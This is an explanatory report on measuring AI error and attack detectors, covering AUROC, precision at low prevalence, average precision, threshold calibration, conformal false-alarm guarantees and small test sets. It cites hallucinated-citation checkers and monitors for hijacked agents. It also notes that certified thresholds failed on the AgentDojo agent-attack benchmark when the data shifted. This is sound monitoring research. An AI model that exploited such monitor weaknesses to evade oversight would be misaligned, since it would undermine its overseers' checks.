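A detector with a high AUROC may raise mostly false alarms, even when the labels are correct and it has learned no shortcuts. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks outputs, but people who act on the alarms also need to know how many are false.

### The case for AUROC

AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so researchers can use it to compare results across benchmarks with very different shares of errors. It also needs no threshold. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, because the developer of a detector rarely knows how common errors will be in use or how much harm a missed error will do. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, recommend AUROC for such comparisons because it weights every ranking mistake equally.

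### Precision depends on prevalence

Let *π* be the prevalence, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Real cases that the detector flags make up *πt* of all outputs, and harmless outputs that it flags make up (1 − *π*)*f*, so

precision = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, with a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10.

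| Prevalence | Real cases | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The ratio of true alarms to false alarms is *π*/(1 − *π*) × *t*/*f*. At 2% prevalence there are 49 harmless outputs for every real case, so half of the alarms are right only if *t* is 49 times *f*. To reach that precision, a detector that catches 80% of errors would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6%. The part of the ROC curve below that rate contributes at most 0.016 to the AUROC, so two detectors can have nearly the same AUROC and very different precision.

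### Checking citations for inventions

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented citations. Its benchmark counts a reference as hallucinated if the work does not exist or if details such as the authors or venue are wrong. These make up 54% of the references in the main test set. The table shows four language models and a simple program that looks up each reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. The ratios and benchmark precision are calculated from the published rates.

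| Tool | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Ratio | Precision on the benchmark | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 9.5 | 92% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 5.9 | 87% | 10.7% |
| DOI lookup | 0.218 | 0.043 | 5.1 | 86% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 2.0 | 71% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 1.3 | 61% | 2.6% |

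About seven in ten of GPT-5.1's flags are correct on the benchmark, but only one in 25 would be correct if 2% of references were hallucinated. Kim and colleagues argue that the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate determines which tool is more precise. The DOI lookup has the lowest false-positive rate, but Gemini is more precise because it catches more than twice as many hallucinated references. Prevalence multiplies every tool's ratio by the same factor, so it changes the tools' precision but not their ranking.

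However, a less precise tool can sometimes be the better choice. Among 10,000 references, 200 of them hallucinated, Gemini would catch 95 and raise 490 false alarms, while Opus would catch 181 and raise about 1,509. Opus would therefore raise about twelve more false alarms for each additional hallucinated reference it caught. Checking those extra alarms may be worthwhile for an author reviewing a bibliography before submission, but too much work for a conference checking thousands of papers.

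The assumed prevalence of 2% is probably too high for such a conference. The company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The share of individual references that are invented must be much lower, unless the company's audit missed most of them. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the precision of Opus would be 2.9%.

The formula also assumes that the two rates stay the same, but they may change. Between May and September 2026, Opus's false-positive rate on the same references rose from 7% to 15%, although the model name and prompt had not changed. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them published after its training data ended.

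### What a threshold catches

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fixed thresholds before testing and measured how many real cases they caught. One detector combined text features with a language model's activations to recognise high-stakes requests rather than hallucinations. It had an AUROC of 0.957, but at a threshold certified, with 95% confidence, to flag at most 5% of other requests, it caught 64% of the high-stakes ones, below the 80% minimum Gao had set.

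That result is better than it sounds, because the threshold was much stricter than 5%. The detector flagged only 0.7% of the other requests, apparently 2 out of 302, judging from the published rates. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be about 67%, but this estimate rests on only two false alarms, so anything from about 36% to 94% is plausible.

The same experiment suggests that detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at low false-positive rates. A detector that used only text features had an AUROC of 0.940, 0.017 lower than the combined detector, but it caught 38% of the high-stakes requests, while the combined detector caught 64%. Part of that gap may come from the thresholds, since the text detector raised one false alarm and the combined detector raised two.

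AUROC and performance at a threshold can move in opposite directions. Gao took a detector that predicts whether a model will refuse a request and changed its training objective to emphasise false-positive rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold certified for a 10% false-positive rate, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the measured false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao ran this exploratory analysis after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at 5% lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

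For agents, the false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per task. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps would interrupt about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks if its mistakes were independent.

### The dispute over average precision

Many researchers prefer average precision when real cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give the usual argument in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. Precision drops as real cases become rarer, and a precision-recall plot shows this drop while an ROC plot stays the same, so the precision-recall plot gives a better idea of what fraction of alarms will be right.

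McDermott and colleagues reply that rarity alone is no reason to prefer average precision for comparing models. The two measures differ in which ranking mistakes lower them most. Suppose a detector ranks seven answers, from most to least suspicious, as error, correct, error, correct, correct, error, correct. Its AUROC is 0.67 and its average precision is 0.72. Swapping the second and third answers corrects a mistake near the top, and swapping the fifth and sixth corrects one further down.

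| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Higher mistake corrected | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Lower mistake corrected | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Correcting a ranking mistake improves AUROC equally wherever the mistake is in the ranking, but it improves average precision much more near the top. Average precision therefore suits cases where reviewers will read only the highest-scoring outputs. It is less suitable when missing an error would do serious harm, because the errors that a detector misses have low scores.

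Average precision can also favour groups where errors are common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positive cases, and repeatedly made the small change to the ranking that most improved average precision. The ranking improved mainly for the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it got worse for the second. The effect was weaker on four real datasets, and results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positive cases. If a chatbot made errors five times as often on legal questions as on cooking questions, a detector chosen by average precision could similarly do poorly on the cooking errors.

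A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed average precision is better than AUROC when cases are rare. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

The two positions are largely compatible. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly want readers to see what precision to expect, while McDermott and colleagues object to using the area under the precision-recall curve as a general rule for choosing models. Once an operator knows how a detector will be used, precision and recall at the intended threshold are more informative than either that area or AUROC.

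### Average precision at a fixed prevalence

Average precision has another problem, which is that values from test sets with different prevalences are not comparable. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, solve this by calculating precision as if every test set had the same reference prevalence, *π*₀. They multiply the number of false alarms by

*π*(1 − *π*₀) / (*π*₀(1 − *π*)),

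where *π* is the prevalence in the test set, and then calculate precision and average precision as usual.

The report's first example had three errors and four correct answers, with an average precision of 0.81. For a reference prevalence of 2%, the multiplier is 3/4 × 49 = 36.75, so each false alarm counts almost 37 times. Precision at the points where the detector finds the three errors becomes 1.00, 0.05 and 0.08, and average precision falls to 0.38. Most of that 0.38 comes from the top-ranked error, which scored above all four correct answers. At 2% prevalence, three errors would come with 147 correct answers, and even with the adjustment, a sample of four is far too small to show that none of them would score above that error.

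The choice of reference prevalence can change which detector ranks first. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positive cases, Siblini and colleagues found that a reference of 50% produced model rankings closer to those from AUROC than to those from ordinary average precision. They recommend a reference close to the prevalence expected in use, or the lowest plausible one to prepare for the worst case. Abbasi and colleagues use this measure for detecting hijacked agents. Their combined regression has an AUROC of 0.879 but scores only 0.23 at a reference of 2%.

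### Setting the threshold

Choosing a threshold on the test data makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose someone sets the threshold just above the highest score among 20 correct answers in the test set. The measured false-positive rate is zero. But a new correct answer from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. The expected false-positive rate is about 4.8%. If 2% of answers were errors and the detector caught all of them, its precision would be about 30% instead of the apparent 100%.

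Using separate data avoids this bias, but the threshold can still fail if conditions change. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks on agents, thresholds intended to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 19% to 20%. Gao calculated that chance would produce a gap that large less than 0.2% of the time, so the calibration and test cases probably differed in some relevant way.

Calibrated scores make it easier to choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an error is 10 times as bad as reviewing a correct answer, an answer is worth reviewing whenever its probability of error exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. This works only if a score of 0.09 means a 9% chance of error.

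When prevalence changes, a calibrated score no longer matches the probability of an error. Suppose a score of 0.80 is well calibrated on a test set in which half of the answers are wrong. An answer with that score has 4 to 1 odds of being wrong. If only 2% of answers are wrong, those odds shrink by a factor of 49, and the probability of an error falls to 7.5%. An operator who knows the new prevalence can correct every score this way. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested recalibration on 30 biomedical imaging tasks and found that decisions stayed close to optimal even when the estimates of prevalence were inexact.

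Recalibrating this way doesn't change the ranking, so it can't separate errors from correct answers that have the same score. Good calibration doesn't guarantee few false alarms. In *HALLMARK*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false-positive rate of the language models but one of the largest calibration errors (0.30). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a calibration error of only 0.04 but three times as many false alarms.

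### Guaranteed false-alarm rates

Some methods limit the false-positive rate without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution. They compare each new score with those of a calibration set that contains only correct answers. The conformal p-value is

(1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (1 + the size of the calibration set).

If three of 99 correct calibration answers score at least as high as the new answer, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. A rule that flags answers with p-values of 0.05 or less would flag the new answer. If correct new answers come from the same source as the calibration answers, the rule has at most a 5% chance of flagging one, averaged over possible calibration sets.

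One unlucky calibration set can still give a threshold with a higher false-positive rate. Gao therefore requires 95% confidence that the chosen threshold keeps the rate within the limit. The strictest threshold flags only scores higher than every calibration score. Its true false-positive rate exceeds 5% only if no calibration score falls in the top 5% of the distribution of harmless scores. With 59 independent scores, the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 is the minimum for a 5% limit. A 1% limit requires 299. One of Gao's experiments, with agents that operate a website, had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. No threshold qualified, so the detector could raise no alarms under this rule, despite its AUROC of 0.874.

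Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, extend the approach to several scores at once, such as semantic entropy and the overlap between repeated answers. Flagging an answer whenever any one of five p-values is below 0.05 could push the false alarm rate far above 5%. Their method instead sorts the p-values and gives each its own limit. For five scores and a target of 10%, before a further safety margin, it flags the answer if the smallest p-value is at most 0.009, or the second smallest is at most 0.018, and so on up to 0.044 for the largest. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of answers in the calibration set, so a single score can trigger an alarm only if the set has at least 114 answers.

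The guarantee holds only if future correct answers resemble those in the calibration set. Li and colleagues label answers with ROUGE-L and include a question only if the model answers it correctly in most samples. If ROUGE-L rejects long correct answers, the set will contain mostly short ones, and the detector may flag long correct answers more often than promised. The guarantee also doesn't cover correct answers to questions the model usually gets wrong. Li and colleagues write that limited diversity in the calibration set mainly reduces the number of errors caught and leaves the guarantee valid, but this assumes the same resemblance. The AgentDojo thresholds show how badly a certified limit can fail when new data differ from the calibration data.

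The guarantee also doesn't make the alarms precise. At 2% prevalence, a detector with 80% recall and a false-positive rate at the guaranteed maximum of 5% has a precision of about 25%.

### Five errors in 200 answers

Rare errors also make a detector's performance harder to measure. The revised HalluScan reports an AUROC of 0.932 for agreement among repeated samples on grade-school science questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.883 to 0.976. Cherif notes that only five of the 200 answers were errors.

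Each of the five errors accounts for a fifth of the AUROC. A sixth error ranked in the middle of the correct answers would have lowered it to 0.86, below the published interval. Bootstrapping can only draw errors from these five, so it can't account for kinds of error that aren't among them. A standard approximation of AUROC uncertainty gives a margin of about 0.15 for five errors and 195 correct answers, three times the margin that Cherif reports.

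The five errors also seem to have all come from one model, SmolLM2. Each of the four models answered 50 questions, and Cherif could not calculate an AUROC for the other three because each one's answers all had the same label. SmolLM2's own AUROC was 0.778. For the pooled AUROC to reach 0.932, the method must have ranked SmolLM2's errors above the other models' correct answers in about 98% of pairs. The pooled AUROC may therefore be high largely because SmolLM2's repeated answers agreed with each other less than the other models' did, whether they were right or wrong.

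Recall is just as uncertain. A detector that catches all five errors could have a true recall as low as 48%. Estimating a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 errors. If 2% of outputs contain errors, finding that many requires labelling about 12,500 randomly chosen outputs.

### What a report on a detector should contain

Researchers should define what counts as a real case, state who or what assigned the labels, and give the number of real and harmless cases in the test. They should also report the threshold, how they chose it without test data, and the true- and false-positive rates with confidence intervals. Readers can then calculate precision for the prevalence in their own setting. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend reporting separate false-positive rates for different kinds of harmless output, because unusual but harmless outputs may cause many more false alarms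 than ordinary ones.

If a detector can abstain, researchers should report how often it does and how they counted those cases. The rule-based checker that Kim and colleagues developed alongside *HALLMARK* left 14% of references undecided. Its recall was 82% when they counted those references as valid and 99% when they excluded them. Counting them as flagged also gave 99% recall, but raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 14%.

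For triage, the most useful figures are precision and recall at the number of outputs reviewers can handle. A precision of 14% may be acceptable if a review takes a minute, since reviewers would still find errors seven times as fast as by checking outputs at random. Advani gives a figure of this kind, estimating that reviewing 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes, although this probably depends on the tasks being familiar.

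Blocking needs stronger evidence because each false alarm stops a useful answer or action. The report should give an upper limit on the false-positive rate for each conversation or task, not just for each message or step. Zero false alarms in 300 harmless tasks rules out a rate above about 1%, but a service with a million harmless tasks a day could still wrongly block up to 10,000. The detector must also produce its score before the answer or action takes effect.

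When a detector is used to estimate how common a behaviour is, knowing its error rates accurately matters more than individual false alarms. If it flags a share *q* of outputs, the estimated prevalence is (*q* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), where *t* is the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. With the first example's rates of *t* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.10, a flagged share of 11.4% gives the correct prevalence of 2%. But if the false-positive rate is really 0.11, the detector flags 12.4%, and the same calculation gives 3.4%. A report that compares two model versions should therefore measure both rates for each version, since a one-point change in the false-positive rate could look like a 70% increase in prevalence.
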